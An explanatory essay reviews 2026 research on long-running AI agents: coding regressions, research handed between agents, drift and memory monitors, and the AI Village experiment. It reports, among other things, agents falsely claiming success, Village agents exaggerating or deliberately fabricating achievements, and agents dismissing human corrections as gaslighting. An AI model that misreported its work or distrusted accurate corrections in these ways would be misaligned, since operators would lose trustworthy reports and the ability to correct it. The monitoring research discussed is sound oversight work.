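With $\gamma$ above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent's progress over three rounds is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another's is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both average 0.4, but with $\gamma = 2$ the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.31. Chen and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of maintainable code. However, the agent works towards the same final version in every round, so late progress may only show that it had more time.

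Most of the 20 models got through a task without a regression less than a quarter of the time, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so more than half the time. The instructions forbade the agents to run tests, which is not how most people use them, so these figures show how often agents cause regressions when they can't check their work.

### The same task on different code

A low score late in a sequence might mean the later tasks are harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, control for this by giving an agent the same task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Each task begins in a new session, so the agent carries over only code. The study covers five coding systems, two models and 100 sequences of three changes each.

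Agents solved the later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. When all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Most of this loss came from inherited failures. In about two thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. The tests were hidden, so agents had no direct way to know that anything needed repair. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the problem in those cases was missing work more than bad code.

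One agent was asked to make a program accept text directly, and the code it wrote split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings. In the next task, it found this code and copied the mistake into another function. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead. The agent had no memory file, but its faulty code misled it much as a false memory would.

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage seemed to disappear. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of failing tests, not code that is harder to build on. The evidence for this is good when the sequences are short and the changes small. But their 95% confidence interval for solving the new task alone runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible. The developers' median change was also only 17 lines, and the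 problems caused by a shortcut may appear only after more than three changes.

In a scheduling program, problems appeared by the third change. When asked to make the program work with Python 3, the agent repaired only the lines in use at the time, whereas the developer defined the missing names once for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Code from later in the project's history relied on the developer's definitions, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. These failures are partly an artefact of replaying the project's history, because anyone adding that code to the agent's version would probably have noticed that the names were missing.

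In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and then gave agents a further task on both the agents' and the developers' versions. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points, even when that code passed the existing tests. Standard measures of the first version's complexity didn't explain the difference. Whether the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted it better.

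These two studies disagree about tested code, perhaps partly because the final tests in Patel and colleagues' study come from the developers' project. Those tests may check for an error message that only the developers' version produces, so an agent could lose points even if its code is no worse.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses newer models and much larger steps. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours allowed for each. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 tasks, none of the nine models succeeded. The tasks average about eight steps, so an agent with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would do about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. This result is therefore compatible with little or no build-up of errors. Zeng and colleagues also found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking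 their work only against their own expectations.

### Research passed from one agent to the next

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a system built at MIT to help agents learn why earlier attempts failed. Agents work one after another on a problem such as sending data between cloud computing centres as cheaply as possible. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes a program, tests it and studies the results. It then saves its code and logs in an Archive and briefly records in a Research Digest what it tried, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the Digest and looks up details in the Archive.

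The researchers compare methods by three criteria. A method is coherent if its decisions draw on the findings and reasoning behind earlier attempts. It is flexible if the agent can freely run code, inspect data and use tools. It is persistent if the search can continue for a long time without getting worse as the history grows. They rate evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter programs and keep those that score well, high on persistence but low on the other two. They rate Glia, their earlier system of independent agents, high on coherence and flexibility but low on persistence, and Engram high on all three. These ratings are judgements about the designs and don't measure how the agents behaved.

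On the data-transfer problem, a published solution by human experts costs $626. Karimi and colleagues ran each method ten times with OpenAI's o3 model and compared their average best costs. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a post about the project, gives the averages for the rival methods. The researchers also tested simpler versions of Engram.

| Method | What later attempts can use | Average best cost |
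|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its own growing history | $902 |
| Single agent with summaries | Its own history, with older parts shortened | $765 |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary) | Earlier programs and their scores | $728 |
| Glia | Nothing from the other agents; the best of four runs counts | $706 |
| Sequence of agents | The best program so far | $700 |
| Engram | Code, results and the Digest | $662 |

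Most of the improvement over a single agent came from restarting with an empty context window. Glia's agents shared nothing and still reached $706. Passing on the best program reduced this only to $700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the written record reduced the average to $662, halving the remaining gap to the experts' solution. Because Glia differs from Engram in other ways, comparing Engram with the code-only sequence is the fairer test of the record.

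One run suggests how the record helped. The agents had a program that cost $772. The next agent tried to restate the task as a mathematical optimisation problem that standard software could solve, and the cost rose to $1,104. Another attempt also failed. A later agent simplified the same approach and cut the cost to $644. A method that kept only the best programs would probably have dropped the idea after the first failure. However, the researchers chose this run as an illustration, and nobody reran it without the Digest to see whether the later agent would still have had the same idea.

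The advantage was much smaller on some other problems. On a task about reusing stored computations, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and OpenEvolve 0.714. On three of six further tasks, Engram and OpenEvolve were almost equal. A record of reasoning probably helps most when a better solution requires a different approach and the first attempts at that approach score lower.

### What the final product shows

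The software benchmarks test whether old features still work after new changes, so a mistake in the third change can still lower the result in the tenth. They rarely reward an agent for learning from a failed idea. Engram scores the best result found so far, which can never get worse. A bad experiment uses up part of the budget, but later experiments don't have to build on the program it produced. Engram therefore gives little evidence about whether agents can maintain something that must keep working.

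A good final product is weak evidence of a coherent course of work. OpenEvolve matched Engram on several tasks, even though Karimi and colleagues rate OpenEvolve's coherence as low. A good program can also come from one lucky attempt that used nothing from the earlier ones. In software, a product that still passes years of accumulated tests is better evidence, because the agent must at least have respected earlier commitments, but the tests don't show whether the agent changed direction for good reasons.

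A control without the accumulated record, like the memoryless runs in *Continual Learning Bench*, would show whether the earlier work made any difference. A repository can develop while the agent stays the same, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes, so it is useful to vary the code and the notes separately. Pan and colleagues change the code and give the agent no notes, while Karimi and colleagues compare agents that inherit only code with agents that also inherit the record. A fuller experiment would set the same late task under four conditions, giving the agent either its own code or the developers' code, each with and without the agent's notes.

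For the newsletter, an evaluator could ask new agents to write issue 30 with the archive and the notes, with only one of them, or with neither. If the agent with neither did as well as the agent with both, the first 29 issues contributed nothing to issue 30. If the agent with only the archive did as well as the agent with both, the notes added nothing beyond the published issues. A clear difference would show only that issue 30 depends on the earlier work, which is also true when the archive drifts.

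## Scores and audits for agents already in use

An operator whose agent already writes a newsletter can rarely rerun issue 30 without the agent's notes. There is no reference answer for scoring next week's issue, and usually no copy of the agent running without its history for comparison. The operator therefore has to use logs of prompts, tool calls, outputs and memory files to find out whether the agent has drifted.

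Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they report that validated monitoring methods were still at an early stage, and they list detecting drift and logging across distributed systems among the open challenges. Researchers proposed several scores in 2026 that an operator could calculate from logs, but most have had very little testing.

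### Comparing prompts with good and bad examples

Many of these scores use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Texts about similar things usually score closer to 1.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, applies this in a plug-in for coding agents such as Claude Code. It comes with short sentences, called anchors, that describe good habits (such as checking a new release at its live web address) and bad ones (such as assuming it works because a status command looks normal). Users can add their own. For each prompt $q$, the plug-in finds the three closest anchors of each kind and compares their average similarities:

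$$\text{drift}(q) = \bar{c}_{\text{good}}(q) - \bar{c}_{\text{bad}}(q)$$

A low score signals drift, despite the name. If the averages are 0.48 for good anchors and 0.52 for bad ones, the score is −0.04. A score below −0.032 triggers an alert, as does a similarity of at least 0.538 to any single bad anchor. The plug-in then adds a warning and the closest anchors to the agent's context.

The main weakness is that $q$ is the user's prompt, so the score measures what the user asks for rather than what the agent does. If a newsletter agent received the same instruction every week but gradually wrote more about cafés, its score would not change.

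Wang tested the score on 100 invented prompts, half of which matched bad habits. The results are given as AUC, the probability that a random good prompt scores higher than a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Anchors written as maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", scored 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUC to 0.79, a much larger gain than a better embedding model gave. Wang acknowledges that the final figure of 0.92 is too favourable, because ten of the anchors came from test prompts that an earlier version had misclassified. Wang also reports 0.83 in the abstract for a separate set of real prompts, but writes in the section on that set that the results are still to come.

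A score with an AUC of 0.92 can still raise many false alerts if bad prompts are rare. At its best threshold, the score classified 84% of the test prompts correctly. If it were equally accurate on good and bad prompts, and 20 of every 1,000 real prompts were bad, it would catch about 17 of them and raise about 157 false alerts. In Wang's own sessions, an estimated 80% of false alerts came from automatic harness messages that the plug-in treated as prompts, which it now filters out.

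The alerts also had little effect on behaviour. Across six models and 20 bad prompts, the average safety rating rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be due to chance. Agents got better at not inventing past agreements, but this improvement would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four measures.

### Twelve signals in one index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a score for the agents' behaviour itself. The Agent Stability Index compares recent interactions with the first 20, using twelve measures in four groups of three. $C$ covers responses, such as whether equivalent questions get similar answers. $T$ covers the choice and order of tools, $I$ covers coordination between agents, and $B$ covers output length, new kinds of error and how often a person has to step in. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable, and the index is a weighted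 sum of the group averages:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B$$

Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Because the index is an average, high scores on some measures can hide a collapse in another. If tool use became completely unstable and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so there would be no alert. If only the measure of human intervention fell to zero, the index would still be 0.93.

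Rath reports that task success was 42% lower in drifting systems than in stable ones (50.6% against 87.3%, a difference of 37 percentage points). All 847 workflows were simulated, although some later passages read as if the data came from real companies. Rath also used the index itself to sort the workflows into stable and drifting. More frequent human intervention is another reported effect of drift, but it is also one of the index's twelve measures. The results therefore illustrate how the index would work if agents declined as the simulation assumes, but they are not evidence that real agents decline this way.

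Like any comparison with a fixed starting point, the index would also penalise useful learning, because an agent usually knows least about its job in its first 20 interactions.

### Distance from a trusted record

An operator can also check the memory instead of the behaviour. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. Repeated summaries turn this into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Their measure of drift after $T$ updates is

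$$\delta = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T),\, E(K)\big)$$

where $E$ is an embedding model, $M_T$ is the present memory and $K$ is the truth it should match. In practice, a log of raw observations that nobody can edit stands in for $K$.

The measure belongs to a larger design called SSGM, for Stability and Safety-Governed Memory. SSGM rejects new entries that contradict protected facts and regularly corrects the memory against the log. If each update adds an error of at most 0.001 and a correction follows every 20 updates, the drift stays below about 0.02 plus any error the correction leaves behind. Without corrections, it could reach 0.2 after 200 updates. The limit on drift follows almost directly from assuming that the corrections work. Lam and colleagues describe SSGM as conceptual and offer hypotheses for others to test, so there are no experimental results yet.

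A similarity score can stay high even when a crucial fact has changed. Suppose the newsletter agent's log contains this rule: "Count cancelled buses as late when ranking routes, and publish our final verdict on the new timetable in issue 30." After several rewrites, the memory has "punctual" instead of "late", which brings back the mistake a reader pointed out in week 12.

The simplest kind of vector counts how often each word occurs. The rule has 20 different words and the corrupted version shares 19 of them, so

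$$\delta = 1 - \frac{19}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{20}} = 0.05$$

Suppose the memory had instead kept the rule's meaning in new words: "A bus that never ran is a late bus in the rankings. Issue 30 will say whether the timetable worked." This version shares few words with the rule, so $\delta$ is 0.69. By this measure, the faithful memory is badly damaged and the corrupted one is almost perfect. In a memory of 2,000 distinct words, changing "late" to "punctual" would give a drift of only 0.0005.

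Embedding models capture more meaning than word counts do, but they can also score a text with an altered fact as more similar to the original than a rewrite that keeps the facts. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small embedding model on 8,327 texts, each paired with a near-copy containing one altered fact and a rewrite that kept the facts. Average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered copies and 0.83 for the rewrites, and the altered copy scored higher in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which exaggerates the gap, but the gap was still large for the shortest rewrites. Training the model for this task reduced the error rate only to about 71%.

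Negation and numbers cause similar trouble. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers depended more on how alike they looked than on how close they were in value. An operator should therefore store important figures, dates and rules as separate fields and compare them exactly.

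### Whether one message still affects the next

Some faults leave each text looking normal. For example, if a harness drops a retrieved document before it reaches the model, each part of the software may report success although the reply no longer depends on the document. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, try to measure this kind of dependence from the messages alone.

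One of their measures, closure, concerns whether the message returned at one turn is the message that arrives at the next. The other, contribution, concerns how much a reply affects what comes back. Let $S$ be the message that a participant receives, $A$ its reply, and $S'$ the next message it receives. Then

$$\varepsilon_A = \frac{I(A; S' \mid S)}{H(S' \mid S)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the next message when $S$ is known, and the numerator is how much of it $A$ removes. If four kinds of next message are equally likely and knowing the reply narrows them to two, the uncertainty falls from two bits to one and $\varepsilon_A$ is 0.5.

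The data were 58 conversations between one of the researchers and AI assistants, eight exchanges between AI models, and 2,171 dialogues between people playing a game. In a test on some of the AI conversations, replacing each reply with one from another turn typically reduced the measured contribution by 87% to 92%, so the measure does respond to the link between messages. But the assistant's contribution was clearly above chance in only 25 of the 58 conversations. The other results were inconclusive, partly because short records contain too little evidence.

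Hafez and colleagues did not really test closure, because the logs stored each message only once and each one automatically matched itself. They say they did not test an alert threshold, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Their method also sorts messages into only two to four broad groups, so replacing "late" with "punctual" would probably not change the score.

### Six questions about each stored item

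All these scores summarise a lot of text in one or two numbers. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues propose asking six questions about each stored item instead. Here is how an operator might answer them for the newsletter's rule about cancelled buses:

| Property | Question | Answer for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | The residents' group approved it in week 12 |
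| Scope | Which users, tasks and periods does it apply to? | Route rankings in this newsletter |
| Mutability | Who or what can revise, replace or lock it? | Only the group can replace it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, when, and what has changed it since? | A reader's letter, which the agent checked against the delay data |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo its effects if it is wrong? | Yes, from a list of the rankings that used it |
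| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy |

The properties overlap, since a rule's source is often the evidence for its authority. But a stored item can be accurate and still fail on one of them, as when an agent correctly remembers a password it no longer has permission to use.

Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 covered mutability, but only 72 covered authority and 27 included any way to roll back a change. None reported how well recovery worked after an error or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues accept that temporary state doesn't need rollback, but argue that permissions, commitments and other lasting records with real consequences do. This seems right, and it means that an operator doesn't need to answer all six questions for every note.

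### What the AOEP-v0 pilot tested

Ding and colleagues turn the questions into pass-or-fail checks in a pilot called AOEP-v0, the first version of their Always-On Evaluation Protocol. In one episode, a user stores a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same entry twice, a colleague proposes a conflicting value, and the owner then asks for deletion. Besides the final answer, which is all an ordinary memory test would check, AOEP-v0 checks whether the deleted value survives in a summary and whether the system acted on a permission that had lapsed.

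Each event in an episode carries labels for its source, how much to trust it, which permissions are in force and which earlier entry it replaces. The system under test receives the events one at a time, without any labels that would reveal the right outcome, and then answers neutral questions about what it has stored. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, score the system on 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or logging a rollback, and on 41 checks for things that should not happen, such as a deleted value reappearing. The two scores are kept separate because a system can avoid leaks by storing nothing.

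The main pilot used nine short fault patterns and seven systems. The five ordinary memory systems all used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | Duties met | Leak checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's own rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Full event text (recent events, everything, or search) | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts facts | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
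| Mem0 itself, in a local set-up | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The three systems that stored full event text got identical scores, so the retrieval method made no difference. They could usually report that a value had been deleted, but they failed to state the current permissions, block forbidden actions, report conflicts or log rollbacks. Extracting facts gave worse results, probably because it removed the labels. In two episodes, Mem0 returned an address that it should have deleted or never trusted.

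Ding and colleagues repeated the test with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none met more than seven duties. They also recorded real operations in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and added untrusted notes. In one case, the agent deleted a song from a music library, and a note then included a request to restore it. The ordinary systems met three to six of the seven duties in these recordings, and each leaked an untrusted instruction once.

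The perfect score in the table shows only that a system can meet the duties, because the program that earned it follows the same rules as the scoring. Ding and colleagues say the pilot doesn't rank memory products or show that deployed systems generally fail. They haven't run the most useful follow-up, which is to add the missing fields to a fact-extracting memory and retest it to see whether such systems only lack those fields or have a deeper problem. The pilot's models were far behind current ones, which might reconstruct much of the missing information from the full event text. AOEP-v0 checks whether a system logged a rollback, but not how much of the damage the rollback repaired or how much effort it took.

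### Detection, false alarms and causes

A useful instrument should detect drift that someone has deliberately introduced, stay quiet when a change is wanted, and help locate the cause of a problem. None of the instruments has passed all three tests:

| Instrument | Detects known drift? | Quiet when change is wanted? | Locates the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Recognises bad prompts, but doesn't check behaviour | Untested | Names the closest bad anchors |
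| Agent Stability Index | Only in simulation | Probably not, because its baseline is the agent's first 20 interactions | Shows which measures changed |
| Distance from a trusted record | Untested, and likely to miss single facts | Unsolved | Not from the score alone |
| Contribution between messages | Responds to swapped replies, but untested on drift | Untested | Untested |
| AOEP-v0 | Yes, for its scripted faults | Partly, since episodes include authorised deletions | Names the failed check |

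AOEP-v0 does best, but it is a test to run on a system rather than a monitor for ordinary logs. An operator could apply its checks to daily work only if the harness recorded the permissions, sources and deletions they depend on.

False alarms are a problem for any monitor that runs for months. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the monitor sends an alert at the first time $t$ when a statistic $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. Raising $b$ reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 weeks, if the checks were independent. Rath's rule of three low windows in a row may not help much, because if each 50-interaction window starts one interaction after the last, the three share 48 interactions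 and provide almost the same evidence.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) treats having a person review an agent and taking it offline as separate decisions. In a simulation, this rule distinguished healthy agents from those with deliberately added drift. But when the reference sample was the wrong size, the metric wrongly flagged about 90% of healthy agents. The Agent Stability Index also compares samples of different sizes, 20 interactions against 50, and Rath reports no false-positive rate.

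Better statistics still can't show whether a change was justified. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who moves house, and say that telling drift from a legitimate update remains an open problem. A record of who authorised each change and where it came from would often show whether it was legitimate, because a new address should be traceable to a dated message from the user.

An evaluator usually has to change something and rerun the agent to locate a cause. Zhu and colleagues do this by replacing an agent's search or memory with a perfect one. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual memories. It runs an agent in pairs of trials to measure how much a retrieved memory affects the agent's actions, rule violations and task success. It then trains a second model to estimate that effect before the agent acts, so daily use requires no reruns. *DriftGuard* identified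 harmful memories in tests with deliberate attacks, but these tests are only indirect evidence about agents that drift without an attacker.

Developers of drift scores could borrow the test design in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), which concerns stored instructions that stop working when outside software changes. The test set has 174 generated changes and 107 real ones, along with 49 unchanged pairs and some harmless edits that should not raise an alarm. An operator could test a monitor in a similar way, using copies of the newsletter agent's files. One copy would have "punctual" in place of "late", another would reword the original rule without changing its meaning, and a third would contain a new measure that the group had approved. A good monitor would flag only the first copy and identify the altered line.

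## Observation of agents running in public for months

People who watch agents in public have to infer possible causes from months of behaviour, unlike an evaluator who changes "late" to "punctual" in a copy of an agent's files and so knows exactly what went wrong. The best-documented example of public observation is the AI Village, where agents built on different models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, such as organising a park clean-up or selling merchandise. AI Digest, a non-profit project that tracks AI capabilities, has run it every weekday since April 2025.

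### How the AI Village works

Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer, internet access and an email account. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that staff usually set a new goal each week and then send one to four further messages. An agent's memory carries over when the goal changes, so observers can see what the same agent does with the same files under very different instructions.

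The harness prompts an agent to update its memory about every 40 actions. The agent writes down what to keep, the harness appends this to the memory file, and a new session starts with the updated file in the prompt. When the file gets too long, the agent has to write a shorter version. It can also ask questions about a past period, which another AI answers from the chat transcript. Agents still forget things. Binksmith's example is an agent that stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

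The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. The working day grew to three hours in July 2025, four in October, and eight by the second half of 2026. Three of the original four agents had left by 24 April 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline. Staff normally add each leading new model and remove agents only when a company withdraws the model, or when an agent can't use the tools or keeps disrupting the others. By late August 2026, the main Village had 27 agents and a side Village open to human visitors had 11 more, according to the AI Village blog.

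AI Digest also publishes a page on each agent. These are the totals for four of them in November or early December 2026:

| Agent | Joined | Active hours | Computer actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 2,038 | 358,414 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1,643 | 191,603 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 1,166 | 197,111 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 725 | 49,897 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 19 months in the Village amount to about one year of full-time human work. But if it updated its memory every 40 actions, it has made about 9,000 updates, compared with 200 sessions in the longest AgingBench runs.

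Claude models write the Village's timeline and the agents' life stories, and AI Digest warns that both may contain errors. Some of these models are also agents in the Village. The errors that are easy to check are small. For example, the timeline gives attendance at a 2025 park event as about 25, while the staff's review gives 23. The summaries' judgements of an agent's character are harder to verify, though researchers can request the full transcripts.

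### Habits that return under unrelated goals

When something goes wrong on its computer, Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to conclude that the computer is broken or under attack. In summer 2025, when the agents were competing to sell merchandise, it kept misclicking, recorded the failures in its memory as software bugs, and came to expect more. It later published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". In June 2026, it spent a week investigating a "hostile environment" inside a text adventure and completed no games, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026). In November, during a project to map the world's AI agents, it reported that the website's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its tests were faulty.

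On 22 June 2026 staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini. The agents persuaded it to run some simple network tests, which succeeded, and it withdrew its theory that afternoon (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026). The retraction didn't last long, according to the model-written history in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a similar crisis in 2025, when staff repaired the agent's computer and talked with it until it seemed better.

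Gemini's habit could come from its training or from a memory file that keeps bringing the old suspicion back. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern. Running a second copy with an empty memory could help answer this. Staff have already run two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to test their harness, giving the second copy a harness based on Claude Code. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence, but they were not comparing the agents' habits.

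Habits that appear in several agents with separate memories are more likely to come from training. Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 both left their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents turned to building infrastructure for the election. A few months later, GPT-5.4 kept busy by repeatedly searching the Village's history. Alternatively, the agents may have copied each other, since they often read the same chat.

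An agent's environment also affects its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 has a strong tendency to count things. In May and June 2026 it wrote thousands of numbered "fragments" a day, and during a later goal about winning games it automated up to 75,000 arithmetic exercises a day. In December, when the goal was to maximise its own joy, it wrote numbered short essays. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* sums this up as "Left alone with a counter, it counts." But Gemini 3.1 Pro also claimed thousands of arithmetic "completions", and other agents produced tens of thousands of numbered pages, jobs and patterns over the summer and autumn. Most of them had been told to maximise something, which encourages counting. Opus 4.5 started counting before it was given that goal, so the instruction can't fully explain its behaviour.

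Tekofsky's review covers the first nine months, in which 19 models pursued 16 goals. Tekofsky concludes that agents developed distinct tendencies that overrode explicit instructions over time. OpenAI's agents abandoned tasks, Gemini agents assumed that systems were broken, and Claude agents exaggerated their achievements. Staff also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. The agents made many more false claims without any sign of such an intention.

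The review also found that agents from late 2025 stayed on task much better than those from the spring. This is good evidence that newer models were better, but it doesn't show that any agent improved with experience. Tekofsky describes the Village as an existence proof, not a controlled experiment.

AI Digest has one rough measure of whether agents keep their commitments. It counts requests from one agent to another and records whether the recipient agreed and followed through. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed through on 88% of 450 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90% of 332, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 90% of 263. These rates are almost the same, although the written descriptions of the three agents are very different. Either the descriptions exaggerate the differences, or the agents differ mainly in what they do when nobody has asked them for anything.

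### How rewriting changes a memory

The Village has produced some clear examples of a memory changing its meaning. During a fundraiser in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory contained a long list of discussion threads to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) traces this to an ordinary note. Gemini had noticed that agents on some outside sites were only talking in circles, and had marked the threads so as not to waste time on them. The warning about context collapse appeared when Gemini compressed its memory. Staff had both versions of the file, so they could see that the change came from the rewriting.

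An instruction from staff changed in a similar way. On 3 November 2026, a staff member told the same agent that its Twitter messages had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting and contacting people. Two days later, the memory file in AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* still quoted the request to refrain "during this time", but it also listed the Twitter campaign as terminated and its posting methods as "permanently suspended". The agent had recorded a temporary pause as a lasting ban, much like the unsupported restrictions that Chu found in summaries of coding sessions. Because it had kept the original wording, the agent could still have noticed the mistake in a later session.

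An invented claim can also become more exaggerated as agents repeat it. Kozobarich describes an example in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Agents working on global poverty built a website that checks eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as proof that their tool was useful and wrote into memory that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries.

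Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, argues that repeated summaries keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that went with it. This fits all three cases. How often it happens is unclear, because people notice and retell the memories that went strangely wrong, and nobody has published a count of those that survived many rewrites intact.

### The fundraiser repeated a year later

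The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise money for it. The agents raised $1,984 in 38 days. In 2026 staff repeated the goal with newer models and aimed for a similar number of working hours, but the agents raised only $510.

Fundraising conditions changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, human viewers could join the group chat, where they helped the agents and became the main source of donations. Staff closed the chat to viewers that summer, so the agents in 2026 had to find donors elsewhere. The 2026 agents also had rules against contacting strangers, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The AI Village team reasonably declines to conclude that the older models were better fundraisers. The team says the newer ones produced better material, including several websites and a promotional video.

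The comparison also can't show how an agent changes over a year, because the 2026 run used different models. Its best evidence of continuity concerns a single week. The agents spent the week before the fundraiser on social sites for AI agents, then directed most of their fundraising at other AIs. On one small blogging site, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The previous week's activity seemed to guide how the agents pursued their new goal, but the same models might have tried raising money from other AIs without any memory of that week.

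### The agents' chronicle of their first 325 days

In February 2026 staff let the agents choose their own goals for a week, and several of them decided to write a history of the Village. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that their event log grew from 276 to 487 entries in two days. The agents divided the past into periods, searched the transcripts for each one, and reserved blocks of entry numbers so that they wouldn't overwrite each other's work.

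The dates were badly wrong at first. Some events appeared in January 2025, before the Village existed, and the log marked 84% of its dates as approximate. The agents collected more than 100 dated headings from the transcripts and worked out a rule:

$$\text{date of day } N = \text{2 April 2025} + (N - 1) \text{ days}$$

Under the rule, day 325 is 20 February 2026. After applying it, the agents announced that all the dates were accurate. They then found 34 events with wrong dates and 24 more that still had dates from before the correction. Even if every date had matched the rule, some could still have been wrong, because the rule only converts a day number into a date. If an agent had recorded an event under the wrong day number, the event's date would have matched the rule and still been wrong.

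The chronicle shows that agents can reconstruct a long history from good records, which is different from remembering it. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been present continuously since the beginning, and it retired that same week. The project shows little about whether agents use their history in ordinary work, because writing the history was the task. Kozobarich found that they usually don't, and that they write guides new agents never see and record lessons they later have to learn again.

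A shared history can also preserve a mistake. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When humans told them so, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. A later Village history presented this as a formative moment when the agents chose to trust their "collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that relied on that history could learn to distrust accurate corrections.

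The published summary of the chronicle project also calls for some caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it and an agent built on that model had helped with the week's historical work. Still, it doesn't read as promotion, since it lists changes that agents had reported as saved but that had silently failed, and describes the agents as bad at noticing such errors.

### The day the agents worked on their memories

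On 25 May 2026 staff told the agents to spend the day improving their memory. The agents couldn't change the harness, but they could reorganise their notes and set up stores outside it. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how most of them arrived at the same design, a short file in the prompt that pointed to a larger collection on the code-hosting site GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 shortened its memory from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened its memory from about 18,000 to 823.

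The most useful idea, from Claude Opus 4.7, was that an agent should turn an important rule into a step that it carries out at a fixed point. Claude had sent the same feedback twice, although its memory contained a rule to check for earlier messages, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocked a chat message until the agent had filled in a short note. This addresses the problem He and colleagues saw in YC-Bench, where an agent wrote down a sensible rule and broke it on the next turn.

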